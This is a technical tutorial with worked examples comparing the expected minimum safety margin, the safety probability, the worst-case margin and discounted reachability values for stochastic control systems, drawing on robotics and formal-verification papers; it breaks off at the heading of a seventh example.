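# Worked examples separating expected safety margin, safety probability and worst-case margin

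## The safety margin and three ways to summarise it

A safety margin is a number that measures how far a system is from failure. Examples are the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle, and the height of a drone above the ground. Engineers who design controllers usually care less about the current margin than about the lowest margin still to come. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods that keep robots out of failure, gives the example of a drone that still has a positive margin but is flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

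If the system is deterministic, the lowest future margin is a single number. With random disturbances, such as gusts of wind or unpredictable traffic, the same starting point can lead to many paths, each with its own lowest margin. Comparing two controllers or writing a requirement then means summarising these margins as one number. The usual choices are the average, the probability that the lowest margin is non-negative, and the worst possible value. People easily confuse these, especially because reinforcement learning (training a controller by trial and error) often produces another, discounted number that somewhat resembles each of them.

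### The margin function and the minimum margin

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A controlled system becomes a Markov chain once its controller follows a fixed policy, a rule that picks the action from the state. Any remaining uncertainty is then due to chance. The symbols x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on denote the states along one path.

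The margin function g assigns a number to each state. A state with g(x) ≥ 0 is acceptable and a state with g(x) < 0 is a failure. A typical choice, which Hsu, Hu and Fisac also mention, is the signed distance to the set of failure states. Outside the set, g is the distance to it, and inside the set, g is minus the distance to its boundary. Other choices are possible, since doubling g or stretching only its positive values doesn't change which states count as failures.

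The minimum margin M is the lowest value of g along one path:

M = min{ g(x₀), g(x₁), g(x₂), … }

M is random because the path is random. (An endless path might have no lowest value, only a limit. A lowest value does exist if the path is finite or ends up in an absorbing state, which is a state the system never leaves.) M is negative exactly when the path enters failure at some time. Its size measures how narrowly the path avoided failure or how deep into failure it went.

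### Average, probability and worst case

The **expected margin**, E[M], is the average of M over all random paths, each weighted by its probability. It measures how close the system comes to failure on average, in the same units as g (metres, for example).

The **safety probability** is the probability that M ≥ 0, and the failure probability p is one minus that. It has no units and depends on g only through its sign. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) also define the safety of a stochastic system as the probability that it avoids unsafe behaviour. A requirement that the safety probability reach a stated level, such as 99%, is a chance constraint.

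The **worst-case margin** is the lowest M over all paths that can occur. Probabilities affect it only by determining which paths are possible. Engineers often have no probabilities, only a set of disturbances they think the system might meet, such as every wind up to a certain speed. The worst-case margin is then the lowest M over all disturbances in that set.

Which of these to use depends on how much harm a failure would do and on what one knows. Hsu, Hu and Fisac compare the chance constraint with the robust condition, under which no disturbance in the set may ever cause a failure. The two conditions are equivalent if the chance constraint tolerates no probability of failure and the probability distribution covers the whole disturbance set. With any positive tolerance, a system can satisfy the chance constraint and still fail, even if every modelling assumption holds. They consider a chance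 constraint reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where a rare bump does little harm, but are much less comfortable with one for a self-driving car, where the dangerous events tend to be the improbable ones.

Both the average and the probability have been criticised. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that averaging the margin at the worst moment is of no use for hard constraints, which a system must never violate, because under a random policy most starting states carry some chance of a violation. They suggest replacing the margin with a cost of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, which turns the average into a failure probability. But Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, object that the probability of a harmful outcome need not indicate how severe the harm is.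 For example, a car that scrapes a kerb in 1% of runs has the same safety probability as a car that hits a wall in 1% of runs.

### Example 1: six steps from a margin of 5

A walker starts at margin 5. At each of six steps, the margin goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, and the walker fails if it drops below 0. There are 2⁶ = 64 paths, each with probability 1/64, and M is the lowest of the seven margins on a path, including the starting margin.

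The worst case takes no work. Six steps down give the margins 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, and no path can go lower, so the worst-case margin is −1. This is also the only path that fails, since a path with even one step up has at most five steps down and cannot get below 0. The safety probability is therefore 63/64, or about 98.4%. The walker satisfies a 98% chance constraint and breaks a 99% one. (Five steps down followed by one up touches 0 exactly. That path counts as safe because a margin of 0 is acceptable; had 0 been a failure, the figure would drop to 62/64.)

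To find the expected margin, let K be the deepest drop below the start, so that M = 5 − K. The average of K is the sum, for r = 1 to 6, of the probability that K is at least r. For example, a path with K = 3 contributes once to each of the first three terms and to none of the others. We therefore need to count, for each r, the paths that ever fall r below the start.

We can count the paths that reach a drop of r by reflection. Swapping up and down steps after a path first reaches that level pairs each path that ends above the level with one that ends below it. The number of paths that reach a drop of r therefore equals the number that end at least r below the start plus the number that end more than r below it. Twenty paths end level with the start, 15 end 2 below it, 6 end 4 below it and 1 ends 6 below it, with matching numbers above.

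| Drop r | Margin 5 − r | Paths ending r or more below | Paths ending more than r below | Paths that reach r | Paths whose deepest drop is exactly r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – | – | 64 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 22 | 22 | 44 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 22 | 7 | 29 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The paths that reach each drop from 1 to 6 add up to 44 + 29 + 14 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 98, so the average deepest drop is 98/64 and

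E[M] = 5 − 98/64 = 222/64 ≈ 3.47.

We can check this total using the last column. Multiplying each margin by its number of paths and adding the products gives 20·5 + 15·4 + 15·3 + 6·2 + 6·1 + 1·0 + 1·(−1) = 222, the same total.

The system therefore has an expected margin of 3.47, a safety probability of 98.4% and a worst-case margin of −1. An engineer couldn't tell from the expected margin alone that the system can fail. The worst-case margin shows that it can, but not that this happens only when all six steps are bad.

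Chapman and colleagues use a summary that lies between the expected margin and the worst case. It is called Conditional Value-at-Risk, and it is roughly the average over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of the total. For the walker, the worst eighth consists of eight paths (one with M = −1, one with M = 0 and six with M = 1), which average 5/8. The worst thirty-second consists of two paths, which average −1/2. The result equals the expected margin when the fraction includes every path and the worst case when it includes only the worst path.

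### Why the average of the minimum comes out lower

The walker's average margin is 5 at each of the seven times, because steps up and steps down balance, so the lowest of the seven averages is also 5. Taking the lowest margin on each path first, and then averaging over the paths, gives 3.47. The average of the lowest margins is never higher than the lowest of the average margins.

The average of the minimum margin can be lower than the minimum of the average margins. Suppose a system has two moments and two equally likely paths. On one path the margin is 2 and then 6, and on the other it is 6 and then 2. Both paths have a minimum of 2, so the average of the minimum is 2. But the average margin at each moment is 4, so the minimum of the averages is 4. Averaging first combines the low margin on one path with the high margin on the other, so the result is not the lowest margin on either path.

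The general proof is about as short. On every path M is at most g(xₜ), whatever the time t. Averaging both sides over paths gives E[M] ≤ E[g(xₜ)]. This holds for each t, so it holds for the t with the lowest average:

E[M] ≤ minₜ E[g(xₜ)]

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that for a concave function (one whose graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points), the average of the function is at most the function of the average. The minimum is concave, so the inequality applies here. The two sides are equal only if the margin is lowest at the same moment on almost every path, which is a strong condition for a random system. In practice, then, a method that averages before taking the minimum makes the system look safer than E[M] would.

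### The discounted safety equation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the branch of control theory that computes the lowest future margin, usually under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. Its classical solvers work on a grid of states, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu, Hu and Fisac put the practical limit at six continuous variables. Reinforcement learning can handle far larger systems, but its standard form adds up rewards over time, which doesn't suit safety because safety depends on the lowest margin. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, set out to adapt the learning methods to work with a minimum instead of a sum.

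Take a deterministic system with a fixed policy and let x′ be the state that follows x. The lowest margin from x onward, V(x), is either the present margin or the lowest margin from x′ onward, whichever is smaller:

V(x) = min{ g(x), V(x′) }

Learning algorithms solve an equation like this by repeated updates. They start with a guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. With this equation, the procedure can get stuck at a wrong value. For an absorbing state with margin 2, for example, the equation is V = min{2, V}. The correct answer is 2, but every number below 2 also satisfies the equation, so a first guess of −100 never changes.

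The remedy of Fisac and colleagues was a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, their discounted safety equation is

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), V(x′) }

With γ = 0.9 in the same absorbing state, the guess of −100 becomes 0.1·2 + 0.9·(−100) = −89.8, so its error shrinks from 102 to 91.8. Each further update multiplies the error by 0.9, and after fifty updates in total it is about 0.53.

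The same thing happens in general when we apply one update to two different guesses. The term (1 − γ) g(x) is the same for both and cancels, and cutting two numbers off at the same ceiling g(x) cannot push them further apart. Each update therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses, over all states, by at most γ. A map with this property is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, call the property a crucial requirement for value iteration, which is this repeated updating, and for Q-learning, its counterpart for learning from experience. They also read γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step.

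With discounting, the solution is no longer exactly the lowest margin. Suppose a path has margins 3 and 1 and then stays at 2 for good. With γ = 0.9, the value is 2 at the last state, 0.1·1 + 0.9·1 = 1 at the middle one, and 0.1·3 + 0.9·1 = 1.2 at the first, where the true minimum is 1. The present margin pulls the value up, and the further off a failure is, the less it counts. With γ = 0.99 the first value is 1.02, and the error vanishes as γ approaches 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Reachability* that γ controls both stability and accuracy, which is awkward because the updates need γ below 1 to converge, while the answer is right only in the limit as γ approaches 1. In their experiments on humanoid robots, the baseline that uses this equation starts training at γ = 0.9 and raises it to 0.99.

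A forerunner of the 2019 equation appeared in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which obtained a contraction from a discounted safety problem. In the version Ganai and colleagues give, the discount multiplies the next state's value directly and the present margin gets no extra weight. Replacing the margin with a cost of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise makes the two equations identical.

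Later work, such as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026), put an expectation over the next state into the 2019 equation to apply it to random systems. The resulting value is not a probability and is not guaranteed to equal the expected margin, which leaves open what it means.

### Papers disagree about the sign

Anyone who compares these papers should check first which sign means failure. The literature has not settled on one.

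| Work | A state is a failure when | The worst moment on a path is |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu, Hu and Fisac | g < 0 | the minimum |
| Rao and colleagues | g < 0 | the minimum |
| Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues | g > 0 | the maximum |
| Chen and colleagues | ℓ > 0 | the maximum |
| Ganai and colleagues | h > 0 | the maximum |
| Chapman and colleagues | g_K > 0 | the maximum |

Translating between the two sign conventions means negating the margin, swapping minimum and maximum, and reversing the inequalities. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the maximum is then at least the maximum of the averages. Changing the sign without swapping minimum and maximum is a mistake, because the minimum of a function that is positive in failure picks out the safest moment on the path. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues could lead readers to make this mistake, because they quote the 2019 update with its minimum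 although their own g is positive in failure.

The papers also differ in how they score acceptable states. Ganai and colleagues define a cost h that is never negative, so every acceptable state scores 0, however far it is from failure. Chapman and colleagues let the designer either score all acceptable states as 0 or give lower costs to those deeper inside the acceptable region. This choice changes the average but not the failure probability. If the walker's cost is the depth of its failure, or 0 when it doesn't fail, then 63 paths cost 0, one path costs 1, and the average worst cost is 1/64. With the full margin the average was 3.47, and nearly all of that came from paths that were never in danger.

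## How averaging lets large margins outweigh likely failures

In the six-step walk, paths that were never in danger supplied nearly all of the expected margin. The surplus on such paths can also offset shortfalls on failing paths, because an average adds all the margins together. If the surplus is large enough, a system that usually fails still has a positive expected margin.

### Example 2: a positive average and a 90% chance of failure

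A system starts in a state with margin 10. Its next state is absorbing and has margin 10 with probability 0.1 or margin −1 with probability 0.9. There are two paths. The safe path has M = min{10, 10} = 10 and the failing path has M = min{10, −1} = −1, so

E[M] = 0.1·10 + 0.9·(−1) = 1 − 0.9 = +0.1.

The failure probability is 0.9 and the worst-case margin is −1. The average margin is still positive, because the unlikely safe path adds 1 to it and the likely failure subtracts only 0.9.

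Discounting makes the system look better still. To carry the discounted safety equation over to random systems, apply it to one path at a time. Its value for a path is the discounted path value D, and the expected discounted minimum margin J is the average of D over all random paths. In an absorbing state with margin m, D is simply m. The safe path therefore has D = 10 whatever the discount factor, and at γ = 0.9 the failing path has

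D = 0.1·10 + 0.9·min{10, −1} = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1,

which gives J = 0.1·10 + 0.9·0.1 = 1.09. At γ = 0.99 the failing path has D = 0.01·10 + 0.99·(−1) = −0.89, and J = 0.1·10 + 0.9·(−0.89) = 0.199.

Both results follow from a shortcut. When the second state is absorbing, D equals (1 − γ) g(x₀) + γM on every path, so

J = (1 − γ) g(x₀) + γ E[M].

J is a weighted average of the starting margin, 10, and the expected margin E[M], 0.1. It can't be lower than E[M], because M never exceeds the starting margin, and it approaches E[M] as γ approaches 1. Even in that limit, J is 0.1, which is positive although the system fails nine times in ten.

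### Example 3: a negative average and a 1% chance of failure

The reverse can happen too. Let the start have margin 1, and let the next state be absorbing with margin 1 (probability 0.99) or −200 (probability 0.01). Then

E[M] = 0.99·1 + 0.01·(−200) = 0.99 − 2 = −1.01.

The failure probability is 0.01, so the system meets a 99% chance constraint exactly. The shortcut gives J = 0.1·1 + 0.9·(−1.01) = −0.809 at γ = 0.9, and J = 0.01·1 + 0.99·(−1.01) = −0.9899 at γ = 0.99.

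Example 2 ranks higher by expected margin, but Example 3 ranks higher by safety probability. Example 2 also has the better worst-case margin, at −1 compared with −200 for Example 3.

### The sign of the average depends on the scale

Take Example 2 again and multiply only its negative margins by 20. The failing state now has margin −20 instead of −1, and

E[M] = 0.1·10 + 0.9·(−20) = 1 − 18 = −17.

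The system behaves as before. The same states count as failures, the safety probability is still 0.1 and the worst-case margin is still negative. Only the margins assigned to failures have changed, which moves the expected margin from +0.1 to −17.

| System | E[M] | Failure probability p | Worst-case margin | J at γ = 0.9 | J at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | +0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 1.09 | 0.199 |
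| Example 2, negative margins × 20 | −17 | 0.9 | −20 | −14.3 | −16.73 |
| Example 3 | −1.01 | 0.01 | −200 | −0.809 | −0.9899 |

A factor much smaller than 20 would also change the sign. With a factor c, the expected margin is 1 − 0.9c, which is negative once c exceeds 10/9, an increase of about 11%. In Example 3, the expected margin becomes 0.99 − 2c, which changes from negative to positive when c falls below 0.495. If a system has some chance of a positive M and some chance of a negative one, a suitable c can give its expected margin either sign.

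Converting the whole margin from metres to centimetres multiplies every value by 100, so the sign of the average stays the same. But when the margin combines two requirements, changing the units of one can change that sign. Suppose a drone must keep clear of obstacles and keep enough battery to get home, and its margin is the smaller of its clearance in metres and its spare flying time in minutes. It starts with 10 metres and 30 minutes, so its margin is 10. With probability 0.1 nothing changes. With probability 0.9 a headwind leaves it one minute short, for a margin of −1. This is Example 2, with an expected margin of +0.1. If the spare time is recorded in seconds instead, the start and the safe path still have margin 10, because clearance is still the smaller number. But the failing path has margin −60, so the expected margin is 1 − 54 = −53.

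### When the average and the probability agree

The trouble disappears if all safe paths have the same margin, all failing paths have the same margin, and one knows both numbers. In the simplest case every safe path has M = +1 and every failing path has M = −1. Then

E[M] = (1 − p)·1 + p·(−1) = 1 − 2p.

The expected margin now determines the failure probability, p = (1 − E[M])/2, so systems with higher expected margins are less likely to fail. But a positive expected margin only means that p is below one half, while a 99% chance constraint requires an expected margin of at least 0.98.

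On each path, the sign of the margin M determines whether the path is safe, except in the borderline case of 0, but the sign of E[M] does not determine whether most paths are safe. The safety probability comes from taking the sign on each path and then averaging. For any system, that average is 1 − 2p if a margin of 0 counts as +1. Judging safety by whether E[M] is positive means averaging first and then taking the sign, which can give a different answer. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) defines the safety probability and the expected margin as separate averages over the same random paths.

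If safe paths have margin a and failing paths have margin −b, the same calculation gives

E[M] = (1 − p)·a − p·b = a − (a + b)p,

which is positive exactly when p is below a/(a + b). In Example 2 this threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909, and the failure probability of 0.9 is just under it. In Example 3 it is 1/201, or about 0.005, and a failure probability of 0.01 is twice as much. A designer who wants a positive average to mean a failure probability below 1% could score safe paths +1 and failing paths −99, since the average is then 1 − 100p. Once margins vary among the safe paths or among the failing ones, a given average is compatible with a whole range of failure probabilities.

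### Average robustness in biochemical models

Researchers in formal verification, which checks systems against precisely stated requirements, have computed both summaries for the same models. They write the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Its quantitative version assigns each path a number called the robustness, which is positive if the path meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. If something must *always* hold, the robustness is M, the lowest margin along the path. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) gives the example of a temperature that must stay at or above 20 degrees, where readings of 21, 23, 19, 22 and 25 have robustness 19 − 20 = −1. If something must *eventually* hold, the robustness is the highest margin along the path.

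Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, extended robustness from single paths to random systems. Each random path has its own robustness, so a model has a distribution of robustness values. They computed the average of this distribution and the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a path meets the requirement. They note that the two usually rise and fall together, but that a system can have a high average robustness and a low satisfaction probability. Example 2 is such a system.

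Their first model, the Schlögl system, consists of four chemical reactions that create and remove molecules of a substance X. It is bistable, meaning that the amount of X settles at either a low or a high level. The simulations start with 247 molecules, close to the boundary between the two outcomes, so chance decides which one occurs. The requirement was that X reach at least 300 within 10 units of time and then stay there for 15 more. In 10,000 simulated runs, the average robustness was −53.15 and the satisfaction probability was 0.4552. The average robustness was +169.89 for runs that met the requirement and −239.52 for runs that broke it.

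These figures fit together by an identity that Bartocci and colleagues use, which in the notation of the examples reads

E[M] = (1 − p)·(average M of safe paths) + p·(average M of failing paths).

It holds for any system with both safe and failing paths, provided that paths with a margin of exactly 0 are counted as safe. Here it gives 0.4552·169.89 − 0.5448·239.52 = 77.33 − 130.49 = −53.16, which matches the reported average up to rounding. The average is negative because, with these two group averages, it is positive only if the failure probability is below 169.89/(169.89 + 239.52), or about 0.415, and here that probability is 0.5448. If the low level of X had been nearer to 300, so that failing paths averaged −100, the overall average would have been about +23 with the same satisfaction probability.

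Bartocci and colleagues wanted both numbers because a satisfaction probability of about 46% doesn't show that the system is bistable. They point out that a system that hovered around 300 and often crossed it could have the same probability. The distribution of robustness has two separate humps, one for each level, and the two group averages show how firmly the system stays at each. The overall average alone wouldn't have revealed the bistability either, since −53 lies between the humps and is typical of neither.

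They then varied the model and measured the correlation between average robustness and satisfaction probability. When they changed one of the reaction rates, the correlation was 0.97 and the relation was close to a straight line. When they moved the threshold of 300 between 50 and 600, the correlation fell to 0.84 and the relation was S-shaped. The definition of robustness explains the second result, because lowering the threshold by 60 adds exactly 60 to the robustness of every path. The average would therefore go from −53 to about +7, but the satisfaction probability increases only by the share of paths whose robustness was between −60 and 0, and a distribution with two humps may have few of them. An engineer also can't tell from a high correlation across settings which average corresponds to an acceptable probability.

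The second model was the Repressilator, a synthetic genetic clock in which three genes switch each other off in a cycle. The requirement was that one protein's level keep alternating between low and high values within set times. The average robustness was −25.888 and the satisfaction probability was 0.35. The robustness distribution again had two humps.

Bartocci and colleagues also used both summaries to design systems. They maximised average robustness, minus a penalty whenever the probability of satisfying the requirement fell below a set level. For the Schlögl system the level was 0.75, and the search could change one reaction rate. Over ten repetitions it reached an average robustness of 348.97 with a satisfaction probability of 1. At the best rates the system was no longer bistable, and X stayed above 550. For the Repressilator they kept the model fixed and tuned the time limits in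 the requirement, which gave an average robustness of 17.20 and a probability of 0.900. The penalty is a sensible guard against cases like Example 2, but it grows only in proportion to the shortfall in probability, so a large enough gain in average robustness can still outweigh it.

Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2016), in *System Design of Stochastic Models using Robustness of Temporal Properties*, added a third model, a small gene circuit that should respond to a signal with a pulse of protein. Its average robustness was −0.2198 and it met its requirement in only 0.14% of runs, whereas the Schlögl system averaged −53.15 and met its requirement in about 46%. The two averages can't be compared directly, because the Schlögl figure is in molecules and the gene circuit's is in units of concentration, where the requirement's upper threshold was 0.7. The researchers stress that the modeller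 chooses the function that measures the margin, that this function is part of the requirement, and that a different choice gives a different robustness. They also consider the separate averages for satisfying and violating paths better indicators of how strongly a system meets or breaks its requirement.

### Two driving controllers

The same kind of disagreement occurs with controllers for simulated cars. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested neural-network steering controllers on a double left turn. They ran each controller 1,000 times with random starting positions and steering noise. The car had to stay within 2.25 metres of its planned path, so the margin was 2.25 metres minus its distance from the path. The two best controllers learned from an expert controller. One imitated the expert's steering directly. The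 other learned a control barrier function, which defines a safe region, and steered to stay inside that region.

| Requirement | Controller | Average lowest margin or robustness | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 m | Imitation | about 0.43 | 97.5% |
| Stay within 2.25 m | Barrier function | about 0.56 | 86.3% |
| Recover from large errors | Imitation | about 0.05 | 70.3% |
| Recover from large errors | Barrier function | about 0.05 | 97.4% |

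On the first requirement, the barrier-function controller had the better average, calculated from the reported confidence bounds, but it failed in 137 runs, compared with 25 for the imitation controller. Lindemann and colleagues attribute this to a long tail of bad runs and prefer the imitation controller. When they looked only at the time after the first ten seconds, the barrier-function controller met the requirement in every run, so its failures came from the start of the turn.

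The order of the two averages is less certain than the order of the failure rates because the averages' confidence bounds overlap (0.25 to 0.61 for imitation, 0.38 to 0.74 for the barrier function). Lindemann and colleagues also recorded every margin below −1.25 as −1.25, so a car that left the road entirely counted the same as one that was 3.5 metres off its path. Without this floor, the controller with the long tail would have had a lower average.

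The second requirement was that whenever a car was more than 1.25 metres off its path after the first ten seconds, it had to get back within that distance in 5 seconds and stay there for 5 more. The two controllers had practically equal average margins, but one failed in about 30% of runs and the other in under 3%.

### The case for averaging

An average accounts for the severity of a failure, which Chapman and colleagues found missing from the failure probability. Changing the bad outcome in Example 3 from −200 to −1 leaves the failure probability at 1% but raises the expected margin from −1.01 to 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020) want a risk measure to reflect both the probability and the severity of a violation, and they advocate risk measures from finance over the usual chance constraint.

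Whether an average does this well depends on what the margin measures. Lindemann and colleagues let the designer convert robustness into a monetary cost, so that severe outcomes count for more. If the margins in Example 2 were sums of money, the average would be the right measure for anyone who could play many times, since a 10% chance of winning 10 against a 90% chance of losing 1 is a slightly favourable bet. But if the margins are distances to a wall, staying far from it on one run does not undo the crashes on the other nine.

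The margins of safe paths also matter. A path with robustness 0.5 still meets its requirement if a disturbance or modeling error shifts it by less than 0.5, and Lindemann and colleagues argue that a lack of such robustness often causes failures in practice. They give the example of a delivery robot that must visit two places and avoid two obstacles. On a map with fixed obstacles, one route had a robustness of 0.01 and another had 0.25. Both were safe, so each had a safety probability of 1. When the obstacles' positions became random, the first route's average robustness fell to about −0.03, while the other's stayed at about 0.25.

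In the same test, though, some routes had nearly the same average robustness but differed in their bad cases. Two routes averaged about 0.24 and 0.25. In 97.5% of samples, the first route's robustness exceeded a value between 0.09 and 0.18, while the second's exceeded about 0.25. Renganathan likewise uses the lower tail of the distribution to assess the risk of severe violation, and the expectation only to assess average robustness.

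Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, considered expected robustness for a drone that searches for hidden targets but chose probability instead, partly because the minimum and maximum operations make the expectation hard to calculate by formula. They also held that probability is the more natural measure when the drone's knowledge of the targets consists of probabilities. However, their method multiplies the probabilities for different times, which is correct only if those events are independent, and the margins along one path of a moving system usually are not.

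A compromise is to score every safe path as 0 and keep the negative margins. The non-negative cost of Ganai and colleagues does this with the opposite sign. Large safe margins then can't offset failures. Example 2 scores 0.9·(−1) = −0.9 and Example 3 scores 0.01·(−200) = −2, so the average is negative whenever failure is possible and still reflects severity. But the score multiplies how often the system fails by how badly, so different combinations of the two can give the same result. If the bad outcome in Example 3 had margin −90 instead of −200, Example 3 would also score −0.9, even though Example 2 fails 90 times as often.

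## How discounting hides late failure

The longer a system runs, the more chances it has to fail. An extra step can lower the minimum margin M but can't raise it, so neither the expected margin nor the safety probability can improve as the run gets longer. Discounting counteracts this by giving later margins less weight.

### Example 4: ten independent steps

This example starts without a discount. At each of ten steps, a system has margin +1 with probability 0.9 or −1 with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps. The average margin at every step is 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−1) = 0.8.

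The path is safe only if all ten steps are good, which has probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.3487. M is +1 on that path and −1 on every other path, so

E[M] = 0.3487·1 + 0.6513·(−1) ≈ −0.303.

An engineer who checked each of the ten steps separately would find a comfortable average margin of 0.8 at every step, even though the system fails in about 65% of runs. The safety probability is already below one half with seven steps (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478) and is about 0.5% with fifty, while the average margin at each step is still 0.8.

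### Example 5: certain failure after N steps

A deterministic system has margin 1 for N steps and −1 forever after, so M is −1 and failure is certain.

The failing state is absorbing, so its discounted path value D is −1. At every earlier state the margin is 1, and the D of the rest is never more than 1, so the minimum in the recursion always picks the D of the rest:

D = (1 − γ)·1 + γ·(D of the rest).

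Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − D = γ·(1 − D of the rest). The gap between D and 1 is therefore 2 at the failing state, and each step back multiplies it by γ. At the start, N steps earlier, the gap is 2γᴺ, so

D = 1 − 2γᴺ.

This is positive when γᴺ is below one half. With γ = 0.99, D is 1 − 2·0.5049 = −0.0098 for N = 68 and 1 − 2·0.49984 = +0.0003 for N = 69. If a controller acts 50 times a second, 69 steps take about 1.4 seconds, so D can be positive even when a crash is certain within two seconds.

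The number 69 also depends on the margins. With margin a before the failure and −b after it, the same steps give D = a − (a + b)γᴺ. D first becomes positive at N = 10 when a = 10 and b = 1, but at N = 460 when a = 1 and b = 100.

Example 4 can now be given its discount. A path whose first bad step comes after k good ones has D = 1 − 2γᵏ, whatever follows, because no margin is lower than −1. Such a path has probability 0.1·0.9ᵏ, and a path with ten good steps has D = 1. Averaging gives

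J = 1 − 0.2·(1 + 0.9γ + (0.9γ)² + … + (0.9γ)⁹).

With γ = 0.9, the sum in brackets is 4.623 and J = +0.075. With γ = 0.99, the sum is 6.281 and J = −0.256. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is enough to change J from negative to positive within ten steps.

### Example 6: a small risk at every step

A system starts with margin 1. At each step it falls into an absorbing state of margin −1 with probability h, and otherwise stays where it is. Since D never exceeds 1, the minimum again picks the D of the rest, and we can average the recursion over the two possible next states:

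J = (1 − γ) + γ[(1 − h)J + h·(−1)].

Collecting the terms with J on the left gives J·(1 − γ(1 − h)) = 1 − γ − γh, and so

J = (1 − γ − γh) / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

For γ = 0.99 and h = 0.001, this is 0.00901/0.01099 ≈ 0.82, close to the maximum of 1. But the system fails within 1,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, and it eventually fails with probability 1.

J is positive exactly when 1 − γ is larger than γh. At γ = 0.99, J is positive for every h up to about 0.0101, even though any positive h makes eventual failure certain. As γ approaches 1, the numerator tends to −h and the denominator to h, so J tends to −1, which is the correct expected margin for an endless run.

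| γ | Example 5: D is positive from | Example 6 with h = 0.001: J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | N = 7 | 0.982 |
| 0.99 | N = 69 | 0.820 |
| 0.999 | N = 693 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9999 | N = 6,932 | −0.818 |
| 0.99999 | N = 69,315 | −0.980 |

### What the limit repairs

D approaches M on any path that reaches its lowest margin after some number of steps n. Let G be an upper limit on the margins. D is never below M, because the recursion only ever combines margins that are at least M. When the path reaches its lowest margin, D equals M. One step earlier, D is at most (1 − γ)G + γ·(D of the rest), so the gap between G and D is at least γ times the gap one step later. After n steps back the gap is at least γⁿ(G − M), which means

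M ≤ D ≤ M + (1 − γⁿ)(G − M).

For a fixed n, the right-hand side tends to M as γ tends to 1. Example 5 reaches the upper limit exactly. If the margins are bounded, J tends to E[M].

The bound depends on n, so a discount factor γ that is accurate for one path may be far off for another that fails later. No single γ below 1 works for every path. But a high discounted value still limits the probability of an early failure.

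Letting γ tend to 1 also leaves the problems of averaging unsolved, as Example 2 showed. This matters for Rao and colleagues, who define a policy's safe set as the states with non-negative value, assuming that γ tends to 1. Their equation gives the same values as J in Examples 2 and 6. Taking the limit corrects the result in Example 6, but the starting state in Example 2 remains in the safe set.

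Learning gets harder as γ approaches 1. Hsu and colleagues found that starting at γ = 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and that their network learned the values poorly. For the harder problems, they started at 0.8 and halved the distance to 1 after every twentieth of the training, up to a ceiling of 0.999999. With γ = 0.999999, D in Example 5 stays negative until N reaches about 693,000.

### Is γ the probability that the run continues?

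Hsu et al., Chen et al. and Rao et al. all describe γ as the probability that an episode continues. On this reading, the episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, and the term (1 − γ)g(x) in the safety equation represents an episode that ends at the current state.

For ordinary rewards, the discount factor γ can be read exactly as the probability that the run continues after each step. If each step gives a reward r, the expected total is r plus γ times the expected total from the next state, which is the standard Bellman equation of reinforcement learning. This works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whereas the average of a minimum is generally not the minimum of the averages.

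We can test the reading for safety by stopping the run at random and recording the lowest margin so far. The run stops at state xₖ with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, since it must continue k times and then stop. The random-stopping value R is the average of the recorded margins.

In Example 5, the run has probability γᴺ of lasting long enough to reach the failure, so R = (1 − γᴺ)·1 + γᴺ·(−1) = 1 − 2γᴺ, which equals D. R and D are equal on every path whose margins never rise, because the current margin is then always the lowest so far. They are also equal whenever all margins are +1 or −1.

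Let q be the probability that the system fails before the run stops. At each step, the run continues with probability γ, and the system then either fails with probability h or faces the same situation again, so q = γ[h + (1 − h)q]. Solving gives q = γh/(1 − γ(1 − h)) = 0.00099/0.01099 ≈ 0.09, and J = 1 − 2q = 0.82, the value in Example 6. This value describes runs that stop after 99 steps on average, about 9% of which end in failure, and gives little information about a run of 1,000 steps.

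### Example 7: the two values have opposite signs

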